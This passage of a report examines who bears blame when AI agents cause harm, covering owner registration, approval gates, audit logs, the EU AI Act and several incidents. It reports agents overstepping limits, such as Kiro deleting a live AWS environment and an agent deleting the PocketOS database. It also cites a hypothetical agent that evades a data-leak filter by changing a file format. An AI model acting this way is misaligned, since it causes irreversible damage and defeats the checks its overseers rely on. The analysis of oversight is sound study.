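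The method can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers. The investigator also has to guess where the agent will look next, unless the agent answers messages. When the method works, it leads to an account with a model host. If a company uses one account for all its agents, it still has to solve the shared-login problem internally.

### Owners in name only

China has built a system that would link agents to people before anything goes wrong. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who include the system's architect and staff of institutions that run it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, and they report no results from its use. Registration is voluntary under present law, though any online service can refuse unregistered agents.

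The design splits the link between agent and owner across two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, including their face, and gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name, and the Center links that number to the person's agents. Each agent can then prove to a website that it has a verified owner without revealing who, and the website keeps the proof. To trace an agent, a legal authority must make the Center hand over the number, then make the ministry match it to a name. For a company's agent, the identity check uses the business register, so a trace would end at the company rather than an individual employee.

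The obvious way around this is to pay, pressure or trick somebody else into registering. He and colleagues call this person a straw principal. The trace then correctly identifies the registered owner, but that isn't the person responsible. They expect this to happen because real-name registration schemes elsewhere have created markets in verified accounts. Their design also makes it easy, since a person who passes the identity check once can then register any number of agents. They admit that finding the responsible person may take a second step that the system doesn't provide.

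That second step would probably look like an ordinary fraud investigation into who paid for the agent, who gave it instructions and who received the money. Tracing still helps, because the straw is at least a witness. But it also makes a vulnerable person, perhaps someone who sold a face scan for a small sum, the first candidate for blame.

Companies can create straw principals without meaning to. If a policy requires every agent to have a named owner, a company can comply by listing one junior employee as the owner of sixty agents, even if that employee can't stop any of them. Before accepting a name, the company could require the owner to show that they can switch the agent off, and ask them to confirm ownership again whenever they change jobs.

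### What traceability costs in privacy

A system that can always identify the person behind an agent can also be used to watch that person. He et al. treat tracing as a setting with four levels: none, once per session, once per call or once per message. Each step up makes it easier to prove which agent did what, but also lets a website build a fuller history of that agent. Because an agent keeps the same public identifier everywhere, websites can pool their histories. The identifier doesn't include a name, but if an agent books one family's appointments, its history soon reveals who the family is.

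Their design hides people's names from businesses, which helps those who don't want every shop their agent visits to know who they are. It offers little protection against the state, because both agencies belong to the same government, only law and policy restrain improper tracing, and the system doesn't notify the person traced. Government agencies can also ask the Center to block a person's agents, and there is no settled procedure for appeal. He and colleagues acknowledge all this and conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing, but they decline to say whether courts do so in China.

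The paper by He and colleagues also compares its proposal with two alternatives. In the European Union's digital identity wallet, users decide what to reveal, which protects them from the state but lets a wrongdoer reveal nothing. A cryptographic scheme could require several parties to cooperate before anyone learns a name, which He and colleagues concede would resist abuse better than their own proposal. It would be harder to run, and a government would probably still appoint the parties.

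Privacy under the Chinese design also burdens victims, because a supplier cheated by an unknown agent can't find out who owns it and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. Planted markers have a different drawback, because they work only if model hosts log what each account's agents read and keep those logs long enough to search them.

Inside a company, the privacy at stake is usually the employee's. If a delegation token includes the clerk's name on every request, the bank, the suppliers and her manager can also see what she was working on all day. Outsiders rarely need her name, so the company can show the supplier only the company's name and the agent's identifier, keep the link to the clerk in a separate record, and let managers open that record only after an incident. It should also give her access, since she may need the record to clear herself.

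## Designing human approval

A delegation token can show that the invoice agent had permission to act for the clerk, but not that she wanted this supplier's bank details changed. Companies try to solve this with an approval gate, which lets a named person stop a bad action and gives the company a record that a human agreed to what the agent did. The software stores the click whether or not the person read the screen, so it is much easier for a gate to produce a record than to prevent a bad action.

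### Which actions wait, and for whom

For the invoice agent, the usual arrangements would work like this:

| Gate | What happens | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | The approver allows each payment and each change to a supplier's details | Her account allowed this action at this time | Whether she looked at it |
| Above a threshold | Payments over €10,000 wait, and the rest go through | Her account allowed a large payment | Who chose the limit, and whether it fits the risk |
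| In batches | She allows 50 payments with one click | Her account allowed the list | Whether she noticed any particular line |
| By two people | A second employee must also agree | Two accounts agreed | Whether the second person checked or relied on the first |
| Review afterward | The agent pays, and she examines a list the next day | Her account opened the list | Whether anyone could still have recovered the money |

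An approval threshold based on amounts would miss the decisive step in the €40,000 fraud, which was the change to the supplier's account number. That change moves no money, so it would go through without approval, and the approver would later see what looked like a large but ordinary payment to a familiar supplier. A better rule would require human approval for every change of bank details.

Thresholds also shift responsibility to whoever sets them. Baum and colleagues, who call such rules escalation conditions, distinguish several ways they can fail. If a bad payment slips under the limit, somebody may have written a poor rule (specification) or configured it wrongly (translation), the software may have ignored it (compliance), or nobody may have checked how it was working (inspection). Responsibility for each failure falls on a different party, and none falls on the approver, who never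 saw the payment.

When a person approves a batch of actions with one click, an investigator should check how the system records it. If the system logs 50 separate approvals with the same timestamp, the record makes the review look much closer than it was. Approval by two people has a similar weakness, because each may assume that the other did the checking. The two lawyers who co-signed the motion in *Wadsworth* did not check it.

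Reviewing an agent's action afterward is not really approving it, because the reviewer can no longer stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and then change the system. Someone who reviews payments the next day can help prevent only later frauds, and only if she can change the agent's settings.

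Even at the strictest approval gate, the record shows only that the agent waited for an answer from the approver's account, not whether she could realistically have refused or what she understood. An approval after two seconds suggests that she didn't read the details, but after two minutes she may have read them or may have been doing something else.

### Ninety-six seconds each

Suppose the approver has 300 actions to approve in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each action, or 72 if breaks and email take an hour each. In 72 seconds she may be able to compare an invoice with a purchase order when both are on the screen, but she can't phone a supplier to confirm a new account number. That call might take five minutes, so phoning about all 300 would take 25 hours.

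The approver has time for careful checks if the system picks out the dangerous cases. If ten of the 300 payments involve new bank details, ten calls take 50 minutes, and she still has about 89 seconds for each of the others, only seven seconds less than without the calls. But she can't pick out those ten herself if all 300 look alike in her queue, so whoever designs the queue has to do it for her.

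Under negligence law's formula for comparing such costs, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies this formula to people who supervise AI. Suppose a five-minute call costs €4 in wages and one change of bank details in a thousand is fraudulent. With €40,000 at stake, the expected loss is €40, ten times the cost of the call. If the account hasn't changed, the risk might be one in 100,000, so the expected loss is 40 cents and a careful company could skip the call. In both cases the formula applies to a decision about procedure, which the manager usually makes.

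The formula doesn't work when a human can't do the check at all. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool because it detects tumours doctors can't see, then asks the doctors to verify its findings.

### How closely people read permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to allow individual actions. Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so careful users might approve nearly as many. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and a user who dislikes it can ask for a different one.

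Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

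Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at spotting rare problems the longer they passively monitor something. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. Tiredness can't fully explain the misses, since about five in six testers missed the command early on. Showing fewer prompts would therefore help, but probably not enough.

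These figures come from the vendor, Anthropic, which published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic's data from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users may have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work and an AI model did the grading.

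The experiment is still relevant to blame. If roughly six people in seven approve a dangerous command, approving one is weak evidence that a particular person was careless. This argument differs from the excuse Thompson rejects, that somebody else would have done the same anyway, because the failure rate helps show what an ordinary person could notice on that screen.

Having a person review the commands that the automated check allows might add little except someone to blame. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. If a company used both checks and its staff performed like the testers, 110 dangerous commands would get through, each approved by a named person.

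When auto mode allows an action on its own, no human has approved that action. Anthropic designed the check that allowed it, and a user or administrator chose the mode or left the default in place. The check is designed never to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To do one of those, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is much better evidence of intention than approving one more prompt after dozens that day.

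### Approving the only option

People may also approve an action because the screen offers nothing better. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects how responsible an overseer feels. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos in which a simulated delivery drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. In each video, a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

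Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. It never greyed out the correct action when there was one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about responsibility, causality and knowledge on a scale from 1 to 7.

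People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose among two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. The other three groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility.

The lost responsibility did not clearly go to anybody else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. The results for the AI itself are less clear, because the abstract reports no change but one test found a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

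Participants who had only one action available also chose more accurately and faster than everyone else. Reducing six actions to four or two brought no detectable improvement. In this experiment, the AI's restrictions made the drone safer only when they left the human nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such a system.

Even the one-action group could refuse, but across all the groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Many approval screens have the same flaw. The approver can reject a payment, but the supplier still needs to be paid and the screen offers no safe way to do it.

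A designer could exploit these results by adding a second option that no reasonable person would choose, which might make approvers feel responsible again without giving them more control. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. Their experiment did not test pseudo-choices, because their AI always removed the worst options first.

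The participants were not trained overseers, no real drone was at risk, and they did not rate the organisation that would have employed them. The experiment also measured how responsible participants felt, not how much other people would blame them. The two can differ, since other people may ignore some differences in an overseer's role, as they did with the nurse in the emergency-patient experiments. An employer may therefore blame an approver who feels that the decision wasn't hers.

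### Blame for disagreeing with the machine

Researchers have measured blame by others with mock jurors and radiologists. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 laypeople two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a missed abnormality in the chest delayed treatment and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had examined the same images. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

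| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case, but jurors judged him much more harshly when he had overruled a correct warning from the AI. Any approver whose screen flags risks and lets her proceed anyway faces the same danger. An approver who lets an agent's bad payment through is closer to the radiologist in the version where the AI also missed the bleed. Half the jurors still found against him in that version, though they were much less likely to do so when they knew how often the AI failed. A deployer that has measured its agent's error rate should therefore keep the figure,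 since the approver may need it in her defence.

The same team then varied the workflow. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. His error and the patient's resulting brain damage were the same in both versions of the case. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found that he had failed in his duty to the patient. When he had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

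The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the experiment also can't predict real verdicts or show whether a second reading would help when the AI misses something. Still, it shows how much a superior's choice may affect the blame a subordinate receives. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers said that hospitals could use such results when deciding which workflow their doctors must follow.

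Htin recommends a similar sequence for other work. For instance, a sentencing system could require a judge to enter reasons before it reveals a risk score, then prompt the judge to reconcile the two if they conflict. An approver could likewise judge an invoice before seeing the agent's proposal. But reading 300 invoices a day twice would leave 48 seconds for each reading, so a company could do this only for its most important payments.

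An approver who expects to be blamed also has a reason to agree with the machine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed how 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians judged a doctor who consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose and whose patient was then harmed. On a 7-point scale of reasonableness, the Americans gave 5.16 to a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give an unusual dose, and 4.74 to one who gave the same dose against the AI's advice. The German physicians also rated the doctor who followed the advice significantly higher, but the German laypeople did not.

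Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiologist studies, told Penn State that this incentive leads to patients undergoing unnecessary tests, because doctors are afraid to disagree with AI. The equivalent harm at an agent's approval gate is a bad payment that the approver doubts but lets through.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours after engineers used the company's own coding agent, Kiro. The *Financial Times* reported the outage the following February, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. The engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.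 Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and called the newspaper's claim about a second event entirely false. Amazon told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

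The two accounts conflict on the second outage and on whether AI mattered, but they are compatible on most of what happened in December. An agent had permission to destroy a live system without a second person's approval, and those facts support at least three different conclusions about blame.

The engineer is to blame if they knew what the role allowed and let Kiro work on a live system unsupervised. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so an engineer who turned the prompts off would be to blame for removing a safeguard on purpose. But Amazon did not say whether Kiro asked this time. An engineer who approved a clear request to delete the environment would deserve more blame than one who approved a vague request to fix a fault.

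By Amazon's own explanation, whoever designed the role could also be to blame. The permissions were broader than expected, which suggests that the engineer may not have known about them, just as Crane didn't know what his Railway token could do. "User error" would be a fair description if the engineer had configured the role, but it would blame the wrong person if another team had.

The case against management starts with the missing second approver. If AWS required one for changes made by people but not for those an agent made with the same permissions, someone senior either chose that difference or failed to notice it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and were tracking its adoption. That would make it harder to fault an engineer just for using the agent.

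After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks this is hard to reconcile with calling the incident user error. The new rule shows that the precaution was available, but not that leaving it out was negligent. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making repairs. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

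The published facts seem to support the charge against management better than the charge against the engineer. A second reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping a proposal to delete a live environment, and only management could require a second review across the company. Amazon also had a commercial reason to blame the user, since it sells Kiro to other companies.

### Scapegoats or safeguards

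Critics of human oversight argue that most approvals exist to supply somebody to blame. Htin calls the overseer a "liability sponge", a term close to Elish's "moral crumple zone". Htin also draws on evidence from outside software. In a 2016 experiment, every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had malfunctioned earlier instead of taking a clearly marked exit. Before Sriwijaya Air flight 182 crashed in 2021, its pilots failed for several minutes to notice that the engine controls had gone wrong. Htin concludes that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to break the law.

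Social workers who use predictive software face a related problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger as an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Baum and colleagues add that approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A busy company therefore has a reason to keep the approval requirement but rush the person who approves.

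Approvals can nevertheless prevent harm. Anthropic's users reject two plans in five, and 143 of its testers refused the dangerous command. Those results compared human approval with a sophisticated automated check, which many deployers don't have, so they don't show that approval is worse than no check. At PocketOS, the agent's request deleted the database without any check, and a prompt naming the live volume would at least have given Crane a chance to refuse. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

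A gate also makes a duty clear in advance, which is Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight never arises by accident, and that an organisation must assign it to particular people and train them. An employee named to confirm every new bank account knows that the job is hers and can object if she lacks the time. If nobody is named, each clerk can assume that another is checking. If the named employee refuses a payment and a manager overrules her, a record can also protect her by showing who made the final decision.

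Each argument is right about a different kind of approval gate. The evidence of inattention is strongest for frequent, similar prompts about single steps, while the better results come from decisions about a whole plan. None of these studies measured how well a trained employee does when she approves three or four irreversible actions a week with her own company's money at stake. She would probably do much better than the testers. Until somebody measures this, a deployer should treat a routine click as weak protection, and as even weaker evidence that the person who clicked was at fault.

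### What a fair gate needs

An approver can be fairly blamed only if she had knowledge and control, which require information, time to use it, the authority to refuse and an alternative to approving. If any of these was missing, her click is little evidence that she was at fault, but the omission can often be traced to the person who should have provided what she lacked.

The approver must see the fact that makes the action dangerous. Besides the old and new account numbers, the screen should show when the number changed and what prompted the change. The agent's own summary is not enough, because an agent misled by a fraudster's email will probably describe the change as routine. If the screen left out the old number, the vendor that designed it or the deployer that configured it is at fault.

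A company must give approvers enough time for the checks it expects. If its policy says that an approver must phone the supplier, her manager has to allow five minutes for the call, and an employer that sets a quota of 300 reviews a day can't later complain that she didn't call. She also needs to be able to read the command she is approving, because more time won't help if she can't. Htin would make a deployer negligent for training people on how to use the system but not on how it goes wrong.

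An approver has authority if she can refuse without asking anyone and without being penalized for it. A company that counts cleared payments per hour, and asks for an explanation only when somebody refuses, takes that authority away in practice, even if its written policy grants it. An investigator can check for this by looking at what happened to the last few people who refused. If nobody has refused anything in a year, either the agent has performed remarkably well or approvers can't realistically refuse.

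A real alternative to approving a payment lets the approver deal with the problem the payment was meant to solve. She might hold the payment, send it to the last confirmed account or pass the case to the treasury team. Her refusal also has to last, because if the agent can resubmit the payment until somebody accepts it, she has only delayed the loss.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require much of this for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts its name on it, which for an agent usually means the vendor. The provider must enable the people who do the overseeing, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

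- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The first and third points cover information, and the last two cover much of what a real alternative requires. The authority to refuse appears in a separate rule, the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

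Neither article expressly mentions time. A court could read a requirement for enough time into "support", or into the requirement that oversight be effective, since nobody can do a five-minute check effectively in ten seconds. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and an employer would probably cite that to defend its quota. The provision on automation bias looks weak as well, because it concerns awareness, and an approver who knows that people stop paying attention after 50 prompts may still do the same.

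For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for police and border authorities where the law considers this disproportionate. Requiring separate verification addresses the main weakness of two-person approval, which is that the second person may countersign without checking the match.

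These duties do not yet apply. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers probably would not.

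Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, not on the employee who approves its actions. She could therefore cite these articles in her defence. If her employer called her an overseer but gave her no power to override the system, she could argue that the employer had broken the law before she made any mistake.

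## Deciding what to log

An approver who says her screen never showed the supplier's old account number can prove it only if the system recorded what the screen did show. If it stored only her click, the click counts against her. Somebody decided what the system would store long before the dispute, probably with storage costs and debugging in mind.

Log granularity, the amount of detail a log records about each action, affects who gets blamed because people's mistakes are often visible without a log. Colleagues can remember who approved an email, but only a log can show what a database returned to an agent at 14:06. When the log lacks that detail, an investigator may see only the humans as possible causes.

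### One email at five levels of detail

Suppose an insurance company's agent emails a repair garage about a damaged car and attaches a file that also contains the details of 212 other customers. The garage reports it the next day. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses too much. The table shows what the insurer could learn from five logs. Each log includes everything in the rows above it. Arguments are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient's address.

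| What the log adds | What it shows here | Question it first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Account and time | "claims-agent-03" sent an email at 14:07 | Did our system send it? |
| Arguments and results | The agent asked the database for one claim, received 213 and attached them all | Where did the mistake start? |
| Blocked attempts, retries and approvals | A filter stopped the first version, the agent changed the file format, and an employee allowed the second version | Who could have stopped it? |
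| Who delegated the task | A claims handler had asked the agent to send the garage "the photos" | What did the person who started it want? |
| Versions of the model, instructions and policy | An administrator had removed a rule about attachments on Monday | Who had changed the system beforehand? |

If the log records only the account and time, the insurer knows little more than the garage does. It would probably question the agent's listed owner, who may have had nothing to do with the email.

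The arguments and results of a tool call can shift the blame from one team to another. Here the agent asked for one claim and the database tool returned 213, so investigators would question whoever built the tool. If the agent had asked for every claim, they would look at its instructions and permissions instead. Nian and colleagues point out that a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the returned data is useless for reconstructing the call.

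If the log contains the employee's approval of the email but not the earlier blocked attempt, she seems to have approved an obvious leak. A log of the whole sequence lets an investigator see that the agent got past the filter by changing the file format, and ask why its designer let it resubmit a blocked email. To judge the employee fairly, the investigator also needs a copy of the screen she saw, to check whether it warned her that a filter had stopped an earlier version.

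The handler asked for photos, so she is largely cleared of blame. If she had typed "send them everything we have", some of the blame would be hers. Her request is much harder to keep on record when several agents pass the task along.

Version records identify people who acted before 14:07, such as the administrator who removed the rule or a vendor that replaced the model overnight. They also protect staff against hindsight, because the insurer can judge the approver by the policy in force that day rather than the stricter one it wrote after the leak. These records take little space, since instructions change far less often than agents act. But the administrators who configure the log may not think to record their own changes.

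### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues turn these questions into a definition of auditability. They want an audit to end in a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

| Property | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
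| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a breach and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete responsibility chain; average length of chain recovered |
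| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection against tampering; time needed to verify the record |

Each property has two measures because one alone can mislead. If a log lists all 20 of an agent's relevant actions but keeps only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct each one, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 25%. A log that records nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

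A system counts as auditable if it meets the threshold the deployer sets for each property. The delay, the average chain length and the verification time describe how good the audit is but don't affect whether the system passes. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a deployer could get a system to pass by setting them low.

The most useful part of the paper for anyone designing a log is its proposition about missing fields. An auditor can decide whether a company followed a rule only if the log entries for the relevant steps together contain every field the rule requires. For example, a company may require an employee to approve every attachment before it leaves the company. To check whether an email followed this rule, an auditor needs to know whether it had an attachment, when the agent sent it, and whether and when an employee approved it. If no entry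 has a field for approval, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". More entries of the same kind would not help, because they would lack the same field.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result". It is also slightly too strong. If the log shows that the email had no attachment, the auditor doesn't need to look for an approval to know that the company followed the rule. For a rule with a condition like this, the missing field matters only when the condition applies, but those are the cases people are likely to argue about.

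An empty approval field is also ambiguous, since nobody may have approved the email, or somebody may have approved it without the system recording it. The measure of lifecycle coverage can't distinguish the two, and Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, goes further and asks that the record show, for every action, which rules applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and what happened next. An entry showing that the system checked the approval rule and found it didn't apply could protect an employee from being accused of skipping approval.

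The framework covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. A machine cannot check from those fields whether an email contains information that could identify a customer, so even in Nian and colleagues' example, a person would probably have to read the email.

A complete responsibility chain shows who took part, but not who was at fault. It includes the approver whether she had ten seconds or ten minutes to decide. A deployer that wants to use the log to assign blame should therefore also require fields for what she saw, how long she had and whether she could refuse.

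### Protecting the record from the people who keep it

A detailed log is worth little if somebody can rewrite it after an incident. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- **None.** Anybody with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only.** The system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- **Hash-chained.** Each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short string computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different string.
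- **Signed.** The system adds a digital signature to entries or batches of entries, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

If someone replaces the approver's name in entry 40 of a hash-chained log, the hash of entry 40 will no longer match the copy in entry 41, and anyone who checks the chain will notice. But a company that controls the entire log could hide the change by recomputing the hashes from entry 40 onward. The chain is much more convincing if someone outside the company, such as an auditor or a customer, regularly receives the latest hash.

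Signatures have a similar weakness, because a vendor that holds the signing key can write a false entry and sign it. Signing a log after an incident proves only that nobody has changed it since the signing, so an investigator should check when signing began.

None of these methods alone would have fixed the Post Office's Horizon records. When a Fujitsu employee added a transaction that appeared to come from a branch, it was a new entry, so a hash chain would have accepted it like any other. Protection against tampering has to be combined with separate logins, because otherwise it preserves entries recorded under the wrong name.

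### What it costs to check and record every action

Developers may worry that all this would slow an agent down, a concern Nian and colleagues address by testing Aegis, a program that runs between the model's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. Aegis extracts the text from each call, checks it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed, hash-chained record.

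Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds for its part of a step, so a user wouldn't notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

Speed therefore seems a poor reason to leave out records. False alarms could matter more. At this rate, an agent that makes 5,000 calls a day would produce about 60 false alarms, and each would either stop legitimate work or add an item to an approver's queue. The rate could be quite different in practice, since the harmless calls were routine operations such as reading files and looking up data.

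The test has other limits, most of which Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They evaluated their own tools, used only open-source projects, and never fully audited a working system. Aegis recorded which component had made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. The 8.3-millisecond figure also leaves out the cost of storing the records for years and paying somebody to read them.

### Asking the agent why it did it

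After an incident, people often ask the agent to explain itself, as Crane did when Cursor deleted the PocketOS database. The answer is weak evidence, because the model generally has at most the text of the log to work from, and someone who had never used the agent could write an equally plausible explanation from the same text.

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that an agent's apology or statement of intent is not reliable evidence of the state it would indicate in a person. Human witnesses also misjudge their own motives, but the three argue that inferring inner states from behaviour is unreliable in a more basic way with agents. They take no position on whether agents have inner states at all. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment. Two of them work at Redpanda, a software company.

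Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because it can influence the next step. But a model doesn't always write down everything that shaped its answer.

A company should still keep these explanations, labelled as the model's output, because they can suggest where to look. If it has also logged the versions and inputs, investigators can test an explanation by running the same model on the same material without the line they suspect, to see whether it still attaches the customer file. They would need many runs with and without the line because the output varies, and they can't run this test if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model.

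### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Much can depend on a record that only one side is supposed to have, as a fatal car crash shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that the company had not given adequate warnings.

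McGee had clearly made a mistake, but the plaintiffs needed to know what the car had detected to establish Tesla's part in the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla normally gets this information. The car's computer packages the data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla, which stores the files under one identifier for the computer and another for the trip. Tesla can then make a video showing what the system detected and what commands it gave before the crash.

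The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said that it had searched for both identifiers, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. After both sides had inspected them, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the entire snapshot. According to the *Washington Post*, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), a hacker known as greentheonly opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

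Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding the data and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data, but she was not persuaded that it had withheld the data on purpose. The plaintiffs also had all the data by then, three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their related costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

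The data gave the plaintiffs a much more specific case against Tesla. They said it showed the car's radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, a video the hacker made from the data shows Autopilot plotting a path straight through Angulo's truck. Tesla's lawyer told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did."

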